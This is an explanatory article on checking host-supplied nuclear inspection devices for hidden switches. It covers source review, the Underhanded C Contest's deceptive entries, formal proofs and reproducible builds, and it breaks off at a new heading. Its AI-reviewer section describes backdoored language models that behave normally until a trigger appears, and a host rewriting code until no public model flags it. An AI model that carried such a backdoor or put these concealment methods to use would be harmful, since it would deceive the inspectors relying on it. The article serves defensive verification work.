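# Checking the firmware and software of inspection devices for backdoors, including those a compiler inserts

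## Why an inspector cannot simply trust the device

Arms control agreements sometimes let one state check another state's declarations on site. An inspector might have to confirm that a sealed container holds weapon-grade plutonium, or that an object due for dismantlement is a real warhead. Nobody can tell by looking, so the inspector relies on an instrument that measures the object's radiation. In many schemes that governments have studied, the state under inspection (the host) supplies that instrument, and software inside it works out the result. The inspector, whom older papers call the "monitoring party", must then find out whether the software does what the two sides agreed and nothing else. Engineers, many of them at American weapons laboratories, have worked on this problem since around 1990. A similar problem now arises with AI chips, whose built-in software issues signed reports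 on what the chip has loaded.

### A detector with two lamps

A small inspection device might have a crystal that flashes when a gamma ray strikes it, a circuit that measures each flash, and a processor that counts how many gamma rays arrived at each energy. That tally is the inspected object's gamma spectrum. The program reduces the spectrum to one number, compares it with a threshold that the host and inspector agreed on beforehand, and lights a green or red lamp, which is all the inspector sees.

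Real prototypes work much like this. Hoibraten (2011) describes a British-Norwegian one, portable and battery-powered, that shows green if fissile material is present and red if it is not. A later version tests whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in a sample lies above an agreed threshold, according to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, an account of the two states' joint work. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built a device that compares the item's spectrum with a reference spectrum, recorded earlier from an item that both sides accept as genuine. Their program gathers the counts into twelve energy bands and computes

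χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the count from the inspected item in band i and Tᵢ is the count from the reference. Identical spectra give zero. The division by Tᵢ allows for the random scatter in any radiation count, which grows with the count itself. One measurement records 262,144 gamma rays and takes two to three minutes. The acceptable χ² depends on how much genuine warheads of one type differ through age and manufacture, so the two states would have to negotiate it.

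Suppose that the two-lamp device does this sum, and shows green when χ² stays under the agreed limit.

### Why the host supplies it

These problems are not hard to solve when the measurements are not secret. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) note in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that inspectors routinely measure nuclear waste and spent fuel with similar instruments, and both sides look at the data. But a warhead's spectrum reflects its isotopes, their amounts and their geometry, and Kütt and Glaser warn that the other side could use it to reverse-engineer the weapon.

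The host therefore wants the spectrum to stay in the box. The hardware, software and procedures that keep classified data in and let only an agreed result out are called an information barrier. A host that received the box from its rival would have to worry that it stores or transmits the spectrum, and the simplest solution is for the host to build the box itself. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, call host supply the most likely arrangement for sensitive items. Their example was a store at Mayak in Russia, designed for up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled weapons. Under the plans of that time, Russia would build the measuring equipment, and American inspectors would see little more than "pass" or "fail" lights.

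In most safeguards inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, the inspecting side designs and builds the system and the host then gets a chance to check it, MacArthur and colleagues note. But who built a device matters less than who last had sole control of it. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz, 2019), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, counts a device as host-provided if the host was the last party to have sole control, even if the host bought it off the shelf. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian deployed warheads at 1,550 each, shows how easily control can pass to the host. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an inspector who brought equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days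 ahead. The host could take it partly apart during an eight-hour examination with the inspector present, and kept it in a host-controlled facility between uses.

### The hidden switch

In the early 2000s, American hosts showed Russian inspectors a detector's green light as confirmation that classified weapon components were real. One of the Russians said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, according to Alexander Glaser in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019). Glaser adds that whoever owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

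A test with an empty container would expose a lamp that is always green. Engineers are more concerned about a hidden switch, an undocumented function that changes the device's result when a secret trigger occurs. In the two-lamp device, one extra condition in the program could turn the lamp green regardless of χ² if the operator holds the start button a second longer than usual. In *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) advise inspectors to watch for triggers such as button timing, radio signals, a canister's bar code and even its weight. The guidelines come from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which led the American work on authenticating the Mayak equipment.

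Tests with known radioactive sources miss such a switch because the host need not supply the trigger while the tests run.

An information barrier makes a false result harder to detect. With an ordinary instrument, an inspector who doubted the lamp's result could ask to see the spectrum, but the barrier hides it. *Challenge Measurements for Authentication* (2009) points out that the barrier therefore protects any hidden switch that could falsify the result.

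Vavrek and colleagues assume that a state would go to the trouble of tampering with the device, and their reasoning is hard to fault. A host that removed a tenth of the fissile material from each warhead and still passed every inspection could secretly build up a stockpile. It may have the resources of an entire state to commit to the fraud, and it has access to the device when no inspector is present.

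### Authentication and certification

The inspector and the host must each check the device before accepting it. Authentication gives the inspector confidence that the device produces true results and has no hidden functions. Certification gives the host confidence that the device is safe to use near its weapons and leaks no secrets. Authentication here does not refer to passwords or proving someone's identity.

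"Authentication" also means different things to different institutions. Kouzes and Fuller report that the IAEA has typically used "authentication" for checking that data are valid, and "vulnerability assessment" for checking the equipment. The UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* uses "equipment authentication" for approval by both sides at once, so the term includes certification. Most of the technical literature on host-supplied devices follows the American usage.

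The two processes have nearly the same requirements. Brotz reduces both to one test, that the equipment has the agreed functions and no others, and MacArthur and colleagues found that lists of good design rules for the two overlap almost entirely. The processes conflict over access, because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. The host fears that an inspector who goes last could plant a transmitter, while the inspector fears that the host could use the same opportunity to plant a switch.

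MacArthur and colleagues think reciprocity gives the inspector some reassurance, since the host will soon be the inspector and so has reason to behave. This probably deters a host from abusing privileges that everyone can see, but it does much less to deter a hidden switch, which is useful only as long as the other side doesn't know about it.

The PNNL guidelines argue that if an inspector cannot establish that a measuring device is credible, using it means trusting the host's declaration about the device, and it would be much cheaper to trust the host's declaration about the canister instead. They apply this argument to design budgets. Software without source code may save a little money at purchase, but somebody then has to reconstruct readable source code from the machine code at enormous expense.

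Taken literally, the argument is slightly overstated. Lying on a form takes almost no effort, but a host that wants to lie through a device has to design a switch, install it and keep it secret, so even a poorly checked device makes cheating harder. Confidence in a device is a matter of degree. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) sketches a curve on which cost rises ever more steeply as confidence increases, and confidence never reaches 100 percent. The paper treats how far up the curve to go as a policy decision.

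No inspection system has yet satisfied both host and inspector. Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that thirty years of research had produced no system that a host would allow near classified items and an inspector would believe. Vavrek and colleagues still called authentication an open problem in 2024. In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026) sought ways to tell whether a detector has changed while in the host's possession.

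### From requirements to a running program

The prototypes are hard to trust partly because they grew complicated. One American system of around 2000 used five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP. Brotz observes that an inspector can check a simple device by eye or with X-rays, but not its programmable parts, because a chip looks the same whatever program it holds. The inspector has to trace the program itself, from the written agreement to the lighting of the lamp.

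Development begins with requirements, a written list of what the device may do. The two-lamp device's requirements are to sort gamma rays into twelve energy bands, compute χ², compare it with the limit, and light one lamp. Under Brotz's rule, if the list is specific and complete, the agreement forbids any function not on it. Programmers then write source code, the human-readable text of the program, in a language such as C.

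A processor cannot run source code. A compiler, which is itself a program, translates it into an executable, the machine code that the processor runs. The compiler, an assembler, a linker that joins the pieces, and libraries of ready-made routines make up the toolchain. An executable is a long string of numbers that even specialists are slow to read. Two compilers, or one compiler with two settings, will usually turn the same source into different executables.

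Somebody then writes the executable into a memory chip in the device. Firmware is an executable that is stored in a device's own memory chips and that starts and controls the hardware. According to the PNNL guidelines, software in such chips is especially vulnerable to a host that wants to make the device pass false items when triggered. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes a design that partly avoids this problem, in which the host provides the hardware that handles the secret data and the inspector provides its firmware. The host must then make sure that the inspector's firmware does not leak the secret data.

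The code that runs during a measurement can differ even from the code stored on the chip. On a device with an operating system, the program may load a library when it starts, and a setting outside the program may determine which one. Vavrek and colleagues warn that someone who checks only the analysis program's source file will not notice if the host has altered that setting.

A switch can enter at any of these points, and a clean result at one point does not show that the next is clean. An inspector may read all of the source code and find nothing wrong while the chip in the device holds different code. Kouzes and Fuller state that detailed examination gives no assurance unless somebody proves that the installed executable corresponds to the source code.

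### Exact and functional comparison

Brotz sorts the checks along this chain into two kinds. An exact comparison tests whether the device holds the agreed copy. The inspector compares the device's executable with one that is already trusted, called the golden copy, and a single differing bit means failure. Li and colleagues use "golden copy" differently, for a trusted reference detector, a whole instrument kept in the inspector's own laboratory. A functional comparison is harder because it tests whether the code or circuit does what was agreed and nothing more. The inspector needs it whenever no trusted copy exists yet, and has to analyse what the code or circuit does and compare that with the requirements or with an earlier product that has already passed.

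Exact comparison takes little computation and is close to certain. *Introduction to Methods Demonstrations for Authentication* (Kouzes, Hansen and Pitts, 2002) describes two ways to do it. If the inspector can copy the memory onto another computer, that computer compares the two files byte by byte. If the comparison has to be done on the device itself, the device computes a hash, a short fingerprint whose length is the same for any file. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find a second file with the same hash, so inspectors can treat files with matching hashes as identical. The paper names SHA-1 and MD5, but researchers have since constructed pairs of different files that share a hash under each, so inspectors today would use a newer function such as SHA-256.

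Brotz acknowledges that functional comparison leaves room for doubt. The methods differ for each link of the chain, and he describes many of the tools as research projects or as nonexistent. He proposes to score a method by trying it on pairs of designs that match and pairs in which one side has been deliberately altered, then counting how often it gets each kind right. This would be better than having no figures, but the score would depend on how well the alterations were hidden, and a team planting test cases is unlikely to work as hard at concealment as a state with a stockpile to protect.

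The inspector makes a slow functional comparison once, and the executable that passes becomes the golden copy for quick exact comparisons at every later inspection. The exact comparisons cannot detect anything in the golden copy that the functional one missed, because if the golden copy contains a switch, a device that matches it exactly contains the switch too.

| Link in the chain | What the inspector asks | Kind of comparison | How to check |
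|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements to source code | Does the source do what the sides agreed, and nothing more? | Functional | People read the source, with help from analysis tools |
| Source code to executable | Did this source produce this executable? | Exact, after a rebuild | The inspector compiles the source again and compares the results |
| The compiler | Does it translate without adding anything? | Functional, in part replaceable by an exact one | The inspector rebuilds the compiler by way of a second, independent one, or relies on less of it |
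| Executable to memory chip | Does the device hold the agreed executable? | Exact | The inspector reads out the chip or compares hashes |
| Running program to requirements | Does the finished device behave as agreed? | Functional | The inspector measures known sources and tries unexpected inputs |

Brotz lists the step from source code to executable among the functional comparisons, because the output changes with the compiler and its settings. The PNNL guidelines make an exact comparison possible by requiring the host to hand over the compiler and the build instructions, so that the inspector's team can produce the same executable bit for bit. The inspector then does not have to read machine code. But because host and inspector run the same compiler, a match shows that both executables came from the same source and does not rule out that the compiler added code to both.

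## Reviewing the source code

The host hands over the source code of the two-lamp device, and the inspector's experts have to compare it with the agreed requirements. Geelhood and colleagues explain in the PNNL guidelines that the source is a good place to look for a hidden switch. A host that plants one will leave it out of the design documents, but the switch must appear in the source if the source and the executable correspond.

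### Five ways to examine a program

In *Strengthening Software Authentication with the ROSE Software Suite* (2006), Greg White of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States listed five methods for reviewing a program: testing it with widely varied inputs, reading its source code, measuring which parts of it the tests have run, analysing the source code with software, and analysing the machine code with software.

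Testing finds ordinary mistakes. Somebody who knows the physics picks inputs near the limits where programs tend to fail, and a computer picks others at random. The developer shouldn't know all the inputs in advance, because they could write code that passes a known test. White says even random inputs could not discover a backdoor. Trying every possible input wouldn't be enough either, because the trigger may be a sequence of inputs. His example is the Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine. Between 1985 and 1987, a flaw in its code made it deliver a huge dose when an operator entered one level, cleared it and entered another. Three patients probably died of the overdoses. White puts the number of sequences at N factorial for N inputs, which is 3.6 million for ten inputs and more than two billion billion for twenty.

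Reading the source code requires someone who knows both the application and the programming language well. A host can make the job much harder without writing anything false, by using obscure constructions or commenting the code in its own language, but misleading comments are worse. Geelhood and colleagues, writing for American inspectors, require the source code and its comments to be in English.

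Coverage tools mark the parts of a program that never ran during the tests. If the two-lamp device has processed a thousand spectra and one block of code has never run, the host has to explain what the block is for. This would catch a crude switch but miss one that has no block of its own, such as an extra term in the χ² sum that equals zero on every day but one.

White also wants tools that analyse the machine code, partly because they might reduce the need to check the compiler. He rules out tools that automatically insert extra checks into the source, though software engineers use them elsewhere. The inspector would be altering the host's program, and the host could no longer trust the program near classified objects.

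White attaches conditions to all of this. The developer must not know exactly how the inspector will examine the program, because the developer could then prepare for it. The inspector needs time and must be able to work without the developer in the room. The agreement should also let the inspector return to the software later, when new tools or suspicions appear. This last condition is probably more valuable now than in 2006, because a state that kept a device's source code from that time could re-examine it with tools that White did not have.

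White had argued a year earlier that programs in simpler languages such as C are easier to authenticate than programs in C++, where the compiler determines more of what the program does. He quotes a colleague who said that anyone who wanted to rig an electronic election should write the software in C++.

### The third container on Fridays

White gives the rule "Every Friday, pass the third container measured" as an example of a switch that input tests miss. The result depends on the clock as well as on the input. White claims that input testing cannot find such a rule, which is slightly too strong. A team would find it by happening to measure a fake as the third container on a Friday, but the team would have no reason to try that, and the host can pick a rarer date.

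Software that analyses the source can find the rule without running the program. It reads the code as a compiler would and maps the control flow, meaning the order in which statements can run and the conditions that determine that order. It marks every place where the program obtains the time, then every variable computed from the time, directly or through other variables. Finally it lists the conditions that use a marked variable and can affect the lamp. The Friday rule has to appear on this list, because the program must compare the day with Friday before it turns the lamp green.

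For a small device, the list should be very short. Kütt and Glaser's prototype stops after a fixed number of gamma rays, so it has little need for a clock, and any line that reads the time needs an explanation. A reviewer can look for other triggers the same way. The Friday rule also needs a counter that keeps its value from one container to the next, so the reviewer can trace everything the program stores between measurements.

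White proposed adding security checks to ROSE, a tool the US Department of Energy had developed to speed up scientific programs of a million lines or more. ROSE reads C and C++ and can write modified source code back out. Commercial analysis tools existed, but their makers kept the tests secret, and a treaty team could not add its own rules. An open tool also suits arms control because both states can examine it.

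ROSE also examines the whole program at once, whereas compilers typically work on one source file at a time. C and C++ allow only one definition of a given type or function in a program. If two files contain conflicting definitions, a compiler that checks each file separately finds no error. The linker keeps the first definition it processes and ignores the other. The build instructions set the order, and few people would look for it there. White describes a working C++ attack of this kind that takes five files and under 60 lines. He writes that existing compilers missed it and ROSE caught it.

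He also recommends Osprey, a tool that checks units of measurement. The programmer labels the starting quantities with their units, and Osprey reports any mismatch, such as a line that compares a count with a count per second. He points to the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 after one part of the software passed imperial units to another that expected metric ones.

White's paper is a proposal and gives no figures for how many hidden switches such tools find or how many false alarms they raise.

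### Rules that remove hiding places

A host can make review easier by writing the program under strict rules. Geelhood and colleagues list many such rules and explain the purpose of some. The purpose of the others follows from how programs work.

| Rule for the host's programmers | Hiding place it removes |
|---|---|
| The program has a single purpose and no extra functions | Support features, such as a database or a log, where a switch looks like housekeeping |
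| No dead code | Instructions that do nothing until a small change elsewhere sends the processor to them |
| No unused variables | Spare memory where the program could store a trigger for later |
| No self-modifying code | A switch that the program assembles only while it runs |
| Agreed limits are read-only | A threshold that the program quietly raises |
| The numeric format of all data is fully specified | Two parts of the program that read the same data differently |
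| No large libraries | A few lines that matter, scattered through huge files that nobody reads in full |
| One module controls the result lamps | A second route to the green lamp |
| The code does not depend on one compiler | Instructions that only one compiler treats in a special way |

Under these rules, a reviewer who finds an unused variable doesn't have to show that it is malicious, because the variable itself breaks the rules and the host must remove it. This matters a great deal between states, because accusing a host of cheating has far more serious consequences than asking it to delete a line.

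Under the guidelines, reviewers should also be able to extract the module that collects the data or the one that analyses it, compile it separately and run it on test data. Preferably, the program does one thing at a time and runs without an operating system. For the lamps, the inspector's team searches the whole source electronically for any other use of the output lines.

White suggests that the developer and the inspector could use the same tool to enforce coding rules. This is in tension with his requirement that the developer not know how the inspector will examine the code. The inspector can avoid this problem by sharing the basic rules and keeping some additional ones private. White also says that extra rules for authentication would give more assurance.

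### The 2015 Underhanded C Contest

The Underhanded C Contest (2015) gives some idea of how much a programmer can hide from a reader. Scott Craver of Binghamton University runs the contest, and entrants write C code that looks harmless but secretly misbehaves. He designed the 2015 task with the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. In the scenario, two imaginary countries had agreed on a detector with an information barrier, and entrants had to write the function that compares a test object's spectrum with a reference spectrum and returns yes or no.

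The function had to reject ordinary mismatches reliably but return "yes" for an object without the fissile material under some special condition that the host could create. Entries earned more points for being short and readable, for a trigger that seldom occurs by accident, and for a flaw that could pass as an innocent mistake if found. In an example from The Register's *Winning Underhand C Contest code silently tricks nuke inspectors*, a country with 1,000 nuclear warheads promises to dismantle 950. It presents 50 real ones and 900 conventional ones, and the detector passes them all.

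Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, reports more than 40 entries, about a third of which used the same trick. An undefined calculation, such as dividing zero by zero, gives a special value called "not a number", and any test of whether that value is larger or smaller than something comes out false. A program that shows red only when χ² exceeds the limit will therefore show green when χ² is undefined. The two-lamp device is vulnerable because its formula divides by the reference count in each energy band, and a band could be empty. To prevent this, the program should check for zero before it divides and show green only after a comparison has succeeded. Few of these entries impressed the judges, since experienced C programmers look closely at any unchecked division.

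Craver separates triggers in the measured data from triggers in the computer's surroundings. Entrants who used the second kind made their programs misbehave when somebody tampered with the clock, changed the number of available processors or altered the ownership of a log file. The PNNL rules would have ruled out most of these triggers before anyone looked for a flaw, since a device with no operating system and no log has no log file to tamper with. White's tracing method suits the clock trigger. The judges preferred triggers in the data because they need no extra assumptions, but inspection experts told them that nobody could rule out tampering with the computer, since the host has physical custody of it.

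The winner was Linus Åkesson, whose *Faking Fissile Material* (2016) contains the whole entry, 66 lines of code in three files. The flaw was that two of the files used different numeric formats for the data that one passed to the other. This made the comparison much less sensitive, so an object with very little fissile material could pass. The rest of the code compared spectra in a standard way, and Craver writes that a reader who misses the mismatch will find nothing else suspicious.

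Each file is reasonable by itself, so reviewers who divide the files among themselves would probably miss the flaw. A whole-program check like the one White describes is best suited to catching it, because the two files define the same name in different ways. A simple coding rule that every file must include the shared definitions for its own functions would also catch the flaw, because the compiler would find both versions in one file and stop with an error. The PNNL rule on numeric formats helps only if somebody checks the code against the written specification, since a host could specify one format and use two in the code.

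Tests could also have exposed it, provided the testers checked more than the yes-or-no result. The distortion affected every spectrum, including those that the program judged correctly. If the inspector's team extracts the comparison function, runs it on harmless spectra and calculates the similarity scores independently, the two sets of scores should disagree almost at once. An information barrier would hide the scores during a real inspection, but the team does not need one when it tests a copy at home with unclassified sources.

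The contest did not measure how often reviewers miss such flaws. The judges first read each entry without its explanation, but they knew that every entry contained a trick. A treaty team would have much more time per line, but it would face programmers with the resources of a state instead of volunteers competing for $1,000. A reviewer who finds a flaw like Åkesson's can't prove that the host put it there deliberately. It makes sense to treat every flaw as an error, have the host correct it, and review the program again.

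The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* noted that there were then no standards for writing or reviewing arms control software. Inspectors had agreed on strategies for hardware, such as picking units at random, but not on how to develop software that both sides could trust.

### AI models as reviewers

Language models can now read source code and report what looks wrong. Their results vary a great deal with the task.

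*MalTotal* (2026) tested the models on malicious code in software repositories. They did best when they received only the snippets directly relevant to a suspicious action, missing none of the malicious Python samples and 2.0 percent of the JavaScript ones. Irrelevant code lowered their accuracy, which is a serious problem for a large codebase but a minor one for a program of a few hundred lines. However, malicious packages usually do something that honest packages don't, such as sending passwords to a stranger. Åkesson's program does nothing of that kind and only computes a sum incorrectly.

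A treaty team may have to run the model on its own computers, because the host might object to its code passing through a company's servers. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested three openly available models on a local server, on 224 files each. All three raised many false alarms, and the paper calls their accuracy "disastrously low". The best was qwen2.5, from 2024. Stronger open models have come out since, so this result is probably a poor guide to what a team could run now.

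The largest trial was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven teams built systems that combined language models with automated testing to search open-source C and Java programs without human help. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), experts wrote flaws by hand and planted them in real software, which might also have contained genuine flaws that nobody had noticed. To report a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it. *SoK* (2026), a study of the final, found that more than 80 percent of these submissions were valid for most teams, but only 61.8 percent for one team. These percentages measure false alarms, but not how many planted flaws the systems missed. The final lasted about 143 hours. The winning team scored 392.8 points and the next team 219.4, and the study attributes most of the gaps between teams to crashes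 and similar failures.

The triggering input would be very useful to an inspector, because anyone can run the program on it and see whether the flaw is real. Many of the competition's flaws made a program crash or misuse its memory, which software can detect automatically, but a device can light the wrong lamp without crashing, so it is harder to tell when an input has triggered the flaw. For the two-lamp device, though, the inspector can write a separate program that computes χ² and ask the model for any spectrum on which the two programs disagree.

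*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) evaluates Lily, a tool that detects backdoors without a language model. Lily runs the old and new versions of a program on automatically generated inputs. It raises an alarm when the new version makes a combination of requests to the operating system that is unusual for that program and that the old version did not make on the same input. In ten-minute trials on real and synthetic backdoors from 13 projects, it detected 90 percent of backdoored individual changes and 83 percent of backdoored releases. It raised false alarms on 0.2 percent of safe changes and 4.3 percent of safe releases.

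These are good figures, but the method suits server software better than inspection devices. Kokkonis and colleagues argue that any meaningful backdoor has to make requests to the operating system. But in the two-lamp device, the harmful act is lighting a green lamp, which the honest program also does, and the device may have no operating system. Lily also needs a clean earlier version of the software, so it could help only when the host delivers an update.

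The AI models do worse without source code. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) report in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* that the best model found 49 percent of the backdoors they had planted in machine code.

None of these trials used the kind of program an inspector faces, a short numerical program whose author worked hard to hide one false result. The contest produced more than 40 deceptive programs for the same task, but they may be a poor test because Craver published many of them, with explanations, in 2016, and a model may have learned the answers from its training data. To measure how well its model reviews detector code, a state will need to write new deceptive programs and honest ones to go with them, and keep both secret.

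### Whose model reads the code

Neither state will want to rely on a model that the other built, but this hardly matters for an inspecting state with good models of its own. It already has the source code, so it can run its model at home and use the output to decide where its experts should look. The host doesn't have to accept the model or even know about it.

The question is harder for a state that has no strong model and would have to borrow one from a rival or a rival's ally. It also matters in a joint review, where both states have to accept the result.

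Anyone who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor in the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that such models are hard to detect because they behave normally under almost all conditions. An inspector could test a borrowed model on a hundred deceptive programs, find that it catches every one, and still be deceived when the host's program contains the trigger, such as a particular variable name. The paper also reports three observable signs of a backdoored model, which may help, though a state that designs a backdoor will presumably read the same research.

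The inspector can take easier precautions. A simple program can delete the comments and rename all the variables before the model sees the code, which destroys most triggers that depend on wording. Several models from unconnected suppliers are harder to corrupt than one. If the model must supply an input that demonstrates each flaw it reports, the inspector can check the flaw without trusting the model. These precautions help little when the model finds nothing, so an empty report from a borrowed model is still weak evidence that the code is clean.

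White's advice about secrecy applies here too, because a host can run every publicly available model on its own program and keep rewriting the switch until none of them detects it. The inspector should therefore keep its choice of model and its questions private, and should review the code again when better models arrive.

### Proving the program correct

Because the program is so small, the two states could also prove that its source code meets a formal specification, a list of requirements in mathematical notation precise enough for a computer to process. For the two-lamp device, the specification might require that, for all permitted counts in the twelve energy bands, the green lamp lights exactly when χ² is below the limit. The proof covers every permitted input, and a separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step. White mentions formal proof only in passing, as something ROSE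 could connect to.

A proof covers every case, which testing cannot do. The word "exactly" in the statement rules out a switch, because a program that also turned the lamp green on Fridays would make the statement false. The proof would also have failed on Åkesson's program, because nobody can prove anything about the sum until both files define the numbers the same way.

Proving the seL4 operating-system kernel correct took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of C, including work on the tools. At that rate, a 300-line device program would take one specialist about eight months. The estimate is crude because a kernel contains little arithmetic, and rounding errors are awkward to reason about. The designers can avoid most rounding errors by using whole numbers. If no count exceeds 262,144, its square is at most about 69 billion, and a 64-bit whole number can hold the entire sum with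 room for extra digits.

The states would also have to negotiate the specification, and if they agree on a limit that is too loose, a fake passes even though the proof is valid. The proof covers only what the program does after it receives the counts. The code that collects the counts from the detector needs its own specification, or the host can put the switch there.

Proofs are attractive for an inspector because finding one takes months, but a computer checks a finished one quickly. The host can therefore do the slow part and hand over the proof with the source code. The inspector reads the specification and runs a proof checker, which can be small enough for each state to write its own. Anyone could write the proof, including an AI model from either state, because the checker would reject a faulty one.

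## Rebuilding the executable from source

Suppose reviewers have read every line of the two-lamp program, and a proof checker has accepted a proof that the green lamp lights exactly when χ² is below the limit. These checks cover only the source code. The host could still install an executable compiled from a different version that contains a hidden switch, and searching the machine code for that switch would be slow and unreliable.

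Compiling the source again and comparing the results takes far less work, but it works only if the build is reproducible. In the definition that *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2025) presents, a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate a bit-for-bit identical copy of the output. The build environment includes the toolchain and anything else on the computer that could affect the output, such as its clock. Many ordinary builds fail this test for reasons unrelated to cheating.

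### Two builds that differ by a date

A C compiler replaces `__DATE__` in the source with the current date. Suppose the two-lamp program uses `__DATE__` in its version label. The host compiles the program on 13 March 2026, and the inspector compiles the same source on 17 April.

| Build | Text stored in the executable | First six bytes of that text |
|---|---|---|
| Host's | Mar 13 2026 | 4D 61 72 20 31 33 |
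| Inspector's | Apr 17 2026 | 41 70 72 20 31 37 |

If a rebuilt executable differs from the one being checked in three of its 8,192 bytes, the two files have completely different hashes. This is because a good hash function scrambles its whole output when any part of the input changes. Comparing hashes therefore shows only that the files differ. A byte-by-byte comparison gives the three positions, and the inspector can see that they fall inside a date.

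Removing the cause of the three-byte difference and insisting on an exact match is much safer than excusing it. On many processors, changing one byte can turn "jump to the green-lamp code if χ² is below the limit" into "jump to the green-lamp code". An inspector who allows harmless differences has to judge each one, and do so again after every update. The host can also arrange for there to be many.

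The programmers could delete the date, but Geelhood and colleagues require in the PNNL guidelines that the build date of every software component be easy to extract and verify. The programmers can keep a date if the compiler stops taking it from the clock. By a widely used convention, the person running the build sets a variable named SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to a number of seconds since the start of 1970, and compilers such as GCC use that time instead of the current time. If both sides set it to 1,770,681,600, both executables will contain "Feb 10 2026", whenever the compiler runs. The states could choose the day they froze the source code. The date would then identify a version of the source, which is more useful to an inspector than the day somebody ran a compiler.

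### Other causes of differing output

Levsen's slides list timestamps first among the common causes of differences between builds, then file paths, then everything else, which Levsen remarks might include backdoors.

Compilers often record the paths of the source files in the executable. If the host's copy is in `/home/anna/lamp` and the inspector's is in `/srv/treaty/lamp`, the longer path can move everything after it to a new address, and every instruction that refers to a moved address changes too. A one-character difference in path length can therefore change thousands of bytes, which would make a deliberate change hard to see. To prevent this, both sides can build in a directory with the same path, or tell the compiler to replace the real path with an agreed one. According to the Debian Wiki, most Debian packages (the units in which Debian distributes software) are reproducible when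 the path and the environment are fixed.

File order matters because the linker usually places the pieces of a program in the order it receives them. If the build script asks for "all files in this directory", different computers can list them in different orders. LWN, a news site about Linux, notes that the order also depends on the computer's language settings, which determine how it sorts names. Writing out the list of files, or sorting it by a fixed rule, keeps the order the same. File order can also affect security, since White's attack with conflicting definitions depended on it.

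Parallel compilation can make a program's build output vary between runs, even on the same computer. A machine with eight cores may compile eight files at once, and the order in which they finish depends on what else the machine is doing. If a tool adds each result to the output as it arrives, two runs can differ. The build script can prevent this by waiting for all the results and joining them in a fixed order. For a 300-line program, compiling one file at a time also removes the problem and takes a few seconds.

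Some causes of a mismatch are more unusual. The May report from Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work across many free software systems, describes a package that had recorded the build machine's operating-system kernel version. It also describes a rebuild of the search tool grep that failed to match, although another rebuilder had marked grep as reproducible. The build had fetched translations from a remote server, so its result depended on what the server held that day. An inspector should build on a computer with no network connection, where a hidden dependency of this kind makes the build fail immediately.

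A linker may also add a build ID, often a hash of its own output. Gevers (2026), in *Re*, explains that the original difference between two builds can lie in debugging information that a later step removes, so that only the ID differs in the finished files. To find the cause, the team then has to compare the files as they were before the removal.

Developers look for what makes builds differ by building the program twice under deliberately different conditions. The Reproducible Builds project's disorderfs tool, for example, presents files to the build in an unpredictable order. A host that wants a quick inspection should run this test before it delivers anything.

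### The inspector's rebuild, step by step

The PNNL guidelines (Geelhood et al., 2001) require a matching rebuild. The host must hand over the commented source code, the executable, documentation of the algorithms, and everything needed to turn the source into an exact duplicate of the executable, including the build instructions and working copies of compilers identical to those the host used. The inspector's team compiles the source independently, and the result must exactly match both the executable the host submitted and the one installed in the device.

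For the two-lamp device, the procedure could go like this:

1. The two states freeze the source code and agree on the build date, the directory name and the order of the files.
2. The host delivers the source, executable, toolchain and build script, and both sides record the hash of every file.
3. At home, the inspector's team sets up a computer that the host has never touched, with an operating system from the team's own supplier, and installs the delivered toolchain.
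4. The team runs the build script with the network disconnected.
5. The team compares its executable byte by byte with the submitted one.
6. During the inspection, the team compares its executable with the one in the device's memory chip.

A mismatch at step 5 most likely means that the build instructions are incomplete. Geelhood and colleagues strongly prefer a compiler that also writes out the assembly instructions it produced for each line of source. With that listing, the team can trace the differing bytes to a line of the program and ask the host about it. The host corrects the source or the build instructions, and the two sides repeat the comparison. They can do all this without accusations, months before an inspector travels.

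A mismatch at step 6 is much more serious. By then the team has shown that the source and instructions produce the submitted executable, so the remaining explanations are a faulty chip, a faulty readout, the wrong version or tampering. Step 5 is therefore worth keeping, even though a match at step 6 would by itself tie the device to the source. Without step 5, a forgotten timestamp would first show up as a mismatch at the host's site, where the team could not tell it from fraud.

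According to the guidelines, the purpose is to ensure that any covert feature leaves evidence in the documentation. If the host adds a switch only to the executable, the comparison fails. Geelhood and colleagues extend the rule to the files that configure programmable logic chips. The host can use the same procedure when the roles are reversed, as in the design where the inspector supplies the firmware and the host worries about leaks.

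An easy mistake in step 3 is to accept a complete copy of the host's build computer. The copy would make a match almost certain, but it would include any program on that computer that interferes with builds, and the rebuild would reproduce the interference. The team should accept only the toolchain and install it on a clean machine.

### Debian's rule of May 2026

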